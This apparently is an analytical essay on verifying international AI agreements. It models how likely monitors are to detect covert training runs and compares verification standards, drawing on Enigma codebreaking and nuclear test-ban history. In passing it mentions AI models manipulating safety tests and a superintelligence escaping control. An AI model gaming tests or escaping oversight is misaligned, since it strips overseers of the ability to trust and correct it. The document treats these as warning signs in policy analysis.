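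*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on every task that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evasion barely changed, from 51 to 52 per cent, and it did not manage to attack fully hardened targets. If a real operation also had a 52 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that five independent operations would all go unnoticed would be 4 per cent. A violator that had to break into many networks would probably be noticed, but one that needed a single strike might not be.

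Companies that sell access to a model can watch for misuse. OpenAI, for example, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity. A government running its own model would not have an outside company watching.

### How the Allies hid their codebreaking

Allied codebreaking in the Second World War is the best historical evidence against relying on detecting a model's use after missing its training. Germany enciphered much of its military radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians had read some of this traffic before the war, and from May 1940 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park regularly read German air force messages. By late 1941 they were deciphering about 30,000 Enigma messages a month.

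Whenever the Allies acted on a message, they risked revealing that they had read it. Before attacking supply ships bound for North Africa, they sent an aircraft or submarine to be seen near the ships, so that the crews would think an ordinary patrol had found them. They also sent patrols to empty stretches of sea, so that their own airmen would not wonder why a single search always found the ships. The Axis navies came to suspect that about 400 Allied submarines were operating in the Mediterranean, though there were 25.

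Five ships once left Naples with vital supplies before the Allies could arrange a sighting. The Allies sank them anyway, then radioed congratulations to a fictitious spy in Naples. The Germans apparently deciphered the message and believed it.

This secrecy made the codebreaking less useful. The Allies sometimes held off attacking a U-boat until they had a cover story. Arthur Harris, the head of Britain's bomber force, was not allowed to know about the codebreaking, which may be why he dismissed orders to bomb German oil supplies.

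Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a history that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, describes how close the Germans came to discovering that the Allies were reading their messages. In 1939 they found deciphered German messages among captured Polish documents. In early August 1943 they noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous for several days. That month an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. A prisoner of war also described a large British and American installation of punch-card machines, but nobody followed this up.

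The German navy preferred to blame radar and treason. By 1944 the Germans were behaving as if the Allies could read Enigma, but they believed the machine itself was unbreakable and still thought somebody must have captured or betrayed the settings.

Britain's reading of German messages stayed secret from Germany until it surrendered in May 1945, five years after Bletchley Park began reading the air force's messages regularly. The public learned the full story only in 1974. If the Germans had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the truth each month, the secret would have had a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting 60 months. If their monthly chance was 1 per cent, it would have had a 55 per cent chance. One famous success cannot establish a typical rate, but it shows that a government can exploit a secret capability for years against an enemy who is looking for leaks.

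Some details are more encouraging for monitors. A spy at Bletchley Park told the Soviet Union that Britain had broken Enigma. The Germans reduced the Allies' gain without understanding it when they added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines in February 1942, and the Allies could not read those messages again until December. The Allies also needed ships, aircraft and armies to benefit from what they read, and even then the war lasted for years.

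A covert AI model used for espionage might stay secret just as long, since a government can read a rival's messages in peacetime without sinking any ships. An attempt to disarm or dominate the rival would be much harder to hide, but the rival might notice it too late to respond.

### Seeing an effect without proving its cause

The Germans could tell from the rendezvous in August 1943 that something was wrong. If Allied patrols had a one-in-four chance of finding any given rendezvous by luck, their chance of finding eight in a row would have been about one in 65,000. That would practically rule out luck, but a traitor, better radar or a broken cipher could each have explained the result. A government that suspected a rival of using a banned AI model would have a similar problem with attribution, which means working out who or what caused an effect.

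Ordinary AI misuse would make it harder to detect use of the model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a noticeable rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Centre attributes this largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Showing that AI had carried out an attack would therefore do little to establish whether anyone had broken an agreement on training.

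Unusual technical progress can be just as ambiguous. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) cites the centre's head, Richard Horne, as saying that major companies were fixing hundreds of software flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. A country that used a covert model to strengthen its own networks might therefore not stand out.

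Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has a covert model, and then suffers a sophisticated attack. It estimates that a rival with such a model would have a 60 per cent chance of making an attack like this within a year. If the rival has no such model, it puts the chance of such an attack from any source at 20 per cent. The attack should raise its 5 per cent estimate to about 14 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation. If no known model or team of hackers could easily have carried out the attack, and the government therefore lowers the 20 per cent to 2, the estimate rises to about 61 per cent.

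Cyberattacks would quickly lose their value as evidence of a covert model, because open models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks. An attack that strongly suggested a covert model in January might be possible for many criminals with open models by August.

Under the agreement to declare large training runs, investigators would also have to rule out declared models, which may lawfully be just as capable. Harack and colleagues describe how monitored hardware could record a model's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights. If investigators obtained a copy of the suspect model, they could compare its fingerprint with those of declared models. A mismatch would not rule out a declared model, because further training would have changed its fingerprint. Investigators working from the victim's side of a cyber attack would normally see only what the model had done and would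 not get a copy of it.

### Is late detection still a warning?

Daley argues that detecting a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants hardware to confirm compliance during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

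He is right if the violator can use the model decisively at once. But if the violator needs months to exploit it, other governments can still prevent or offset much of the gain, even though they can't recover every copy of the weights. They could repair their networks, change their codes, move their missiles and speed up their own research. Late detection then still gives them the kind of warning that matters for a verification standard, provided they know what to defend against.

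The earlier monthly arithmetic can be extended to cover this second window. If d₁ is the chance of discovering the project during training and d₂ is the chance of discovering it during exploitation with enough time left to respond, the overall chance is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

To reach an overall detection probability of D, monitors need

d₁ ≥ 1 − (1 − D)/(1 − d₂)

In the earlier example of a nine-month run and a three-month response, a 10 per cent chance of detection each month gave a 47 per cent chance of timely detection. If the violator needs another 12 months to exploit the model, detection at any point in the nine months of training or the first nine months of exploitation would be early enough, and the chance rises to 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

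The table shows how likely monitors must be to discover the project during its nine months of training if the overall requirement is 90 per cent.

| Time needed for exploitation | 1% monthly chance of discovery during exploitation | 10% monthly chance | 30% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 months | 90% | 86% | 71% |
| 12 months | 89% | 74% | None |
| 24 months | 88% | 9% | None |

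The 1 per cent column applies to a use hidden as well as the Allies' codebreaking was, and in that case the second window hardly helps monitors. At 30 per cent, which might apply to a conspicuous building programme, monitors could miss every training run and still meet the requirement if exploitation took a year. If exploitation takes less than three months, as it might for a software attack, monitors have to discover the project before training ends.

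A stricter overall requirement leaves less room to relax the standard for training. Suppose governments want a 99 per cent overall chance of detection and exploitation takes 12 months. If the monthly chance of detecting the model's use after training is 10 per cent, monitors must find 97 per cent of projects during training. If it is 30 per cent, they must find 75 per cent.

Weak attribution also reduces the benefit. Suppose monitors have a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing suspicious effects, but half of what they find is too ambiguous to act on. Their monthly chance of finding something they can act on is then 5 per cent, and the detection requirement for training in the 12-month case rises from 74 to 84 per cent.

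The formula also assumes that a project that escapes detection during training is no better than others at hiding afterwards. In practice, loyal staff and good security would help it at both stages. If one project in 20 could evade monitors throughout, the monitors would have to find 86 per cent of the others during training to detect 90 per cent of all projects, again assuming 12 months of exploitation and a 10 per cent monthly chance of detection.

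A violator would also consider the risk of detection when choosing how to use its model. If a few cyber attacks could give it a decisive advantage, the ability to detect a missile factory would not justify a lower standard for detecting training. Monitors would have to judge the second window for detection by the quickest and quietest use that could be decisive.

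## What standard makes sense when no one knows whether a covert gain would be decisive?

Governments would have to choose a verification standard before anyone knew whether a covert gain in AI would be decisive. If they waited to find out, a rival might already have the advantage by the time they knew. The rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty do not all favour the same standard.

### Three choices in two possible worlds

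Suppose a government can agree to a strict standard, agree to an ordinary one, or do without an agreement. It counts a rival's decisive advantage as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival would cheat. A violation that monitors miss causes a loss of 100 if covert gains are decisive and 10 if they are gradual.

Monitors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation in time under the strict standard and a 50 per cent chance under the ordinary one. Monitoring also exposes secrets and delays lawful work, causing a loss of 8 under the strict standard and 2 under the ordinary one. Without an agreement, an open race causes a loss of 10 through spending and accidents. If gains are decisive, the rival also has a 40 per cent chance of winning the race.

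In the decisive world, the strict standard has an average loss of 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 + 8 = 9. The other losses are calculated the same way. A choice's regret is its average loss minus that of the best choice in the same world, and the last column gives the larger of its two regrets.

| Choice | Loss if covert gains are decisive | Loss if they are gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | 9 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
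| Ordinary standard | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| No agreement | 50 | 10 | 41 |

A government that minimises its expected loss needs to estimate how likely it is that a covert gain would be decisive. If the probability is 20 per cent, the ordinary standard has an expected loss of 4.8, the strict standard 8.3 and the open race 18. The strict standard becomes the better choice only above 63 per cent. The earlier calculation from five premises put the probability at about 17 per cent.

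A government that compares only worst cases would pick the strict standard, because its largest loss is 9, against 12 for the ordinary standard. A government that minimises its largest regret would pick the ordinary standard. With only these two standards to choose from, the regret rule gives the same answer as treating both worlds as equally likely.

The choice of standard depends as much on the cost of monitoring as on the chance that a covert gain would be decisive. If better technology cut the cost of the strict standard from 8 to 4, the strict standard would be the better choice whenever that chance was above 14 per cent. Making strict monitoring cheaper could therefore do more to settle the dispute than further debate about how likely a decisive gain is.

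### What happens without an agreement

Imperfect verification should be compared with an open race, which is the real alternative, rather than with perfect verification. A government that insists on the strict standard may end up with no agreement. Suppose its rival would certainly accept the ordinary standard but might refuse the strict one and end the talks. Even if the government were certain that covert gains were decisive, it should demand the strict standard only if the rival were more than 93 per cent likely to accept it. If the rival were only 80 per cent likely to accept the ordinary standard, the threshold would be 74 per cent.

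Nuclear arms control shows what can happen without an agreement. New START expired without a successor, and the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), nuclear-armed countries are investing in deterrence instead. The United States is expanding its missile defences, and France plans a larger arsenal.

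Arms races are also expensive. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. They studied Iraq's weapons programmes, the great-power rivalry before the Second World War, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Some harms from having no verified rules on AI are already visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that companies have rushed products to market and not fully met their safety commitments, while American and Chinese lawmakers have backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. The United States also restricts chip exports to over a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones. If it could verify how buyers used the chips, it might not need such broad restrictions.

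### Racing as a hedge

A critic could reply that the table undervalues racing. A country in an open race has some protection against its rival's covert gains, because it keeps building stronger models even when it doesn't know what the rival is doing. A country that keeps an agreement to stop gives up that protection. If the government were certain that its rival would cheat, its loss in the world where a covert gain is decisive would rise from 12 to 52 under the ordinary standard, slightly worse than in an open race. Under the strict standard, the loss would be only 13.

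A leader confident of winning has a further reason to race. If it thought its rival had a 1 per cent chance of winning instead of 40, its expected loss from racing would be 11 in the world where a covert gain is decisive, and it would rather race than accept the ordinary standard. The table also leaves out whatever the leader hopes to gain by winning.

An agreement can preserve much of the insurance by permitting some research. Suppose lawful research keeps a country close enough to the frontier that an undetected violation has only a 50 per cent chance of being decisive. In the decisive world, the ordinary standard's loss falls from 12 to 7 and the strict standard's from 9 to 8.5. The ordinary standard now has the lower loss in both worlds, so the government can choose it without knowing which world it is in.

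The agreement to declare large training runs preserves this hedge. A pause would preserve less of it, though governments could still let researchers work on defences and keep their teams together.

Nuclear testing limits included hedges too. The 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons did not take effect until 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the United States used the delay to test new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Each side then worried less about small violations because it thought the other already had the data it needed. In 1992 Congress voted to end American tests after 1996 unless another country was still testing.

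A similar delay before an AI agreement took effect might reassure both governments, but it would also encourage a rush of large training runs. Permitted research has other drawbacks. Being ready to resume work would also help a team cheat, and if the main danger is losing control of AI, lawful research may bring that danger closer.

### Should governments plan for the worst case?

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They recognise that this is difficult, because the more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to leave the worst case out of their plans. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Russian and Chinese planners fear an American one today. The corresponding fears about AI are that a superintelligence will escape control and that a rival will cross some threshold first.

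The table partly supports their argument. A government that chooses by the worse world will pick the strict standard even if the chance that covert gains are decisive is only one in a thousand. The table's losses are also averages, and the true worst case is that the rival cheats and monitors miss it. The loss is then 108 under the strict standard and 102 under the ordinary one, so a government that planned literally for the worst case would choose the ordinary standard because it is cheaper. Every standard short of certain detection leaves some chance of disaster, so a government has to decide how large a chance it can accept.

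The precautionary argument gives extra weight to losses that cannot be reversed. A government can relax monitoring that proves too strict, and its companies can make up for delayed research, but it may never recover from domination by a rival. If the government therefore counts a decisive defeat as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the strict standard becomes the better choice whenever the chance that a covert gain would be decisive is above 6 per cent.

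The argument from irreversibility is a much better case for strictness than the worst-case rule, because it still takes probabilities into account. But irreversibility also makes an open race more dangerous. If a defeat counts as a loss of 1,000 and a covert gain would be decisive, the expected loss is 410 in an open race and 102 under the ordinary standard. Even a government certain that a covert gain would be decisive should accept the ordinary standard if its rival had less than a 79 per cent chance of accepting the strict one.

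### How much certainty does an agreement need?

Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof monitoring system that covers 80 per cent of a country's AI hardware and ask how much the other side should worry about the remaining 20 per cent. They say there is "no short answer", because the answer depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

Covering 80 per cent of the chips would not give an 80 per cent chance of detection, since a violator would use the other 20 per cent. If the country had two million chips, 400,000 would be unmonitored, enough to complete 10²⁶ calculations in about a week. That much unmonitored computing power would defeat an agreement to halt AI development, but it might be tolerable if the two governments only wanted a general idea of each other's progress, or mainly wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

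*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments have often pursued more than one, as the Nixon administration did with the ABM Treaty. Two governments might therefore sign the same AI agreement for different reasons and disagree about how certain they need to be of each other's compliance. A government that wants to protect its lead may object to violations that one seeking a stable balance considers harmless.

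The limit can depend on political aims as much as on what monitors can detect. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the head of the American arms control agency recommended limiting underground tests to 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised this to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits, but the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

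Harack and his colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The INF Treaty came fairly close, but it took years to negotiate and focused narrowly on one kind of missile. They think AI monitoring could be adjusted more finely, because governments would have many tools they could use more or less intensively.

### When inspections expose secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring that reveals too much. Their model has one country that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. In each period, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished, and S is the most that the other country could offer for compliance. If τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, then, leaving out the model's discount for delay, an agreement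 deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the cheat has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need a 22 per cent chance of detecting the effort. If faster technology raises the chance of success to 20 per cent, monitors need a 63 per cent chance of detecting it.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspections reveal enough weaknesses, the monitoring country may prefer attacking or arming to keeping the agreement, so the inspected country will refuse them. If it refuses any monitoring good enough to give a 50 per cent chance of detection, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. Faster AI progress could rule out an agreement in the same way.

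Coe and Vaynman find, however, that if inspections exposed no useful secrets, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough, no matter how large the gain from cheating. High stakes alone therefore do not make an agreement impossible. Governments that want stricter monitoring should put much of their effort into methods that protect secrets.

This conflict between reassurance and secrecy did Iraq great harm. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and he had some reason to, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the hidden programmes without learning how he was protected. American officials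 took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

Openness can embarrass a state as well as endanger it. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown France how few military supplies Britain had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard".

The INF negotiators reached a treaty by settling for narrower inspections than the United States had first proposed. It initially wanted inspections at any time and in any missile-related facility, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise the banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted that risk.

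### When opponents exploit uncertainty

Some demands for better verification come from people who do not want an agreement. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that opponents of arms control justify political objections with technical claims that nobody can disprove. They can also block a treaty by supporting it only on terms that the other country will refuse. In the United States, a minority of senators can do this because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

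The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit shows how this can happen. The US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests with a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock underground weakens seismic waves, so the formula overestimated explosions elsewhere. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. After scientists corrected for this, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would explain.

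The treaty provided for an exchange of test data that would have improved the correction, but only after ratification. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted the estimates and wanted more certainty first. They thereby helped to delay the data that could have made the estimates more certain, and the exchange did not take place until 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the real obstacle to tighter limits was that several administrations were unwilling to stop developing new weapons.

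Supporters of a treaty can manipulate the standard too. During the Obama administration, New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, an article on a proposed ban on making material for nuclear bombs, described conservatives' fear that officials would declare whatever half-measures they could negotiate to be "effective verification". Governments can guard against both kinds of abuse by setting the standard before they know which monitoring terms the other side will accept.

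Daley thinks espionage and domestic politics could create a feedback loop. A country that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

For example, monitors might ask for hourly records from a data centre with 100,000 chips. The operator fears that the records would show when its laboratory starts and abandons experiments, so it offers monthly totals that may be wrong by 5 per cent. That error could hide about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations a month, or 6 × 10²⁵ a year. Opponents of the agreement then describe the model a country could train with that much computation and insist on the hourly records.

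AI could help monitors find violations in limited data, but it could also help them uncover secrets. A country handing over records would have to consider what future AI systems might infer from them. A similar conflict arose early in the nuclear age. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States thought promises to disarm meant nothing without verification, while the Soviet Union thought verification without disarmament was practically espionage.

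Daley does not think governments can break the loop completely, but suggests ways to slow it. Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and let the inspected country check what was collected and disclosed. When critics describe a way to evade detection, a panel that both sides trust should test whether it works before anyone demands more access.

### Stricter standards for larger runs

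Requiring the same detection probability for every violation would waste effort on small ones. If a missed run of twice the threshold has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive, and one of 20 times the threshold has a 50 per cent chance, the earlier reassurance formula requires a 50 per cent chance of detecting the smaller run and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the larger. A standard that rises with the size of the run is also more practical for monitors, because larger runs are easier to find.

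The agreement would still have to count all parts of a split training run as one run. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) proposes a different kind of graduated standard for nuclear weapons, with stricter verification than New START for agreements that cover smaller, mobile and easily hidden weapons. That would raise the requirement where monitors are least likely to meet it. The possible harm from a violation is a better basis for the standard. Where monitors can't meet that standard, governments should change the limit or strengthen their defences.

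### Limits set below the danger level

Governments could also set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs. These might include AI doing more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual increases in computing. Developers would slow down or pause when the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards were.

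Most of these signs would come from inside declared laboratories, so they would not expose a covert project. Setting the compute limit below the level considered dangerous would help more. If the parties think runs of 10²⁷ calculations are dangerous and set the limit at 10²⁶, a violator would need a run ten times the limit to reach the danger level. By Parshall's estimates, finding a dispersed run of that size would take only about an eighth as many inspections as finding one at the limit.

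To keep this margin, both countries give up monitored models that might have been safe and useful. The margin also shrinks as training becomes more efficient, and a tenfold margin might last only a year or two.

### Tightening the standard as evidence arrives

Governments could start with the ordinary standard and tighten it if covert gains began to look decisive. They would have to prepare in advance. Harack and his colleagues say that replacing existing hardware with chips that have new security features would take at least a few years. They suggest starting with the most advanced chips and then extending the system to others.

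Suppose it costs an extra 1 to install equipment that stays switched off until the parties need it. If covert gains are decisive, the government has a 50 per cent chance of recognising this in time, in which case it switches to the strict standard and bears its full cost. Its average loss is 11 in the decisive world and 4 in the gradual one. The largest regret is 2, lower than for either fixed standard. This plan has the lowest expected loss if the probability of the decisive world is between 50 and 67 per cent. If the government's chance of recognising the danger in time is 90 per cent, that range widens to between 28 and 91 per cent.

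The plan therefore depends on early evidence, such as a widening gap between the best models and their rivals. The parties would need to agree beforehand on which evidence triggers the stricter standard, because a country pulling ahead would have little reason to agree later. They would also need a rule for relaxing the standard, or each tightening would become permanent.

### Agreed responses to ambiguous evidence

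The limit on underground nuclear tests had a clause, informally called the "whoops" clause, that allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year because designers could not predict the exact size of an explosion. An AI agreement could make the same allowance for training runs that exceed its limit by up to 10 per cent. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations, an extra 10²⁵ would make little difference to a model's abilities, and the parties would avoid a crisis over an accounting error.

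Larger discrepancies need a different response. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* describes a US allegation that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon. The organisation that monitors the global test ban said it had detected nothing consistent with a test at the alleged time and place. The article warns that such a dispute can harden both sides' positions and give the United States an argument for keeping its own testing options.

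Gallagher describes how Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin proposed in 1961 to treat disputes over compliance as a continuation of the negotiations. The parties would discuss what a rule meant, why a country might have broken it, how to correct the breach, and what would happen if it continued. For AI, the parties could agree that an unexplained discrepancy leads first to a request for records, then to a visit within days. If a country refused the visit, the other side could suspend some of its own obligations.

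Talks can also become an excuse for delay. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Deadlines would make delay harder and give governments more time to stop a covert project. In the earlier example of a nine-month run, responding within one month instead of three would raise the chance of stopping it in time from 47 to 57 per cent.
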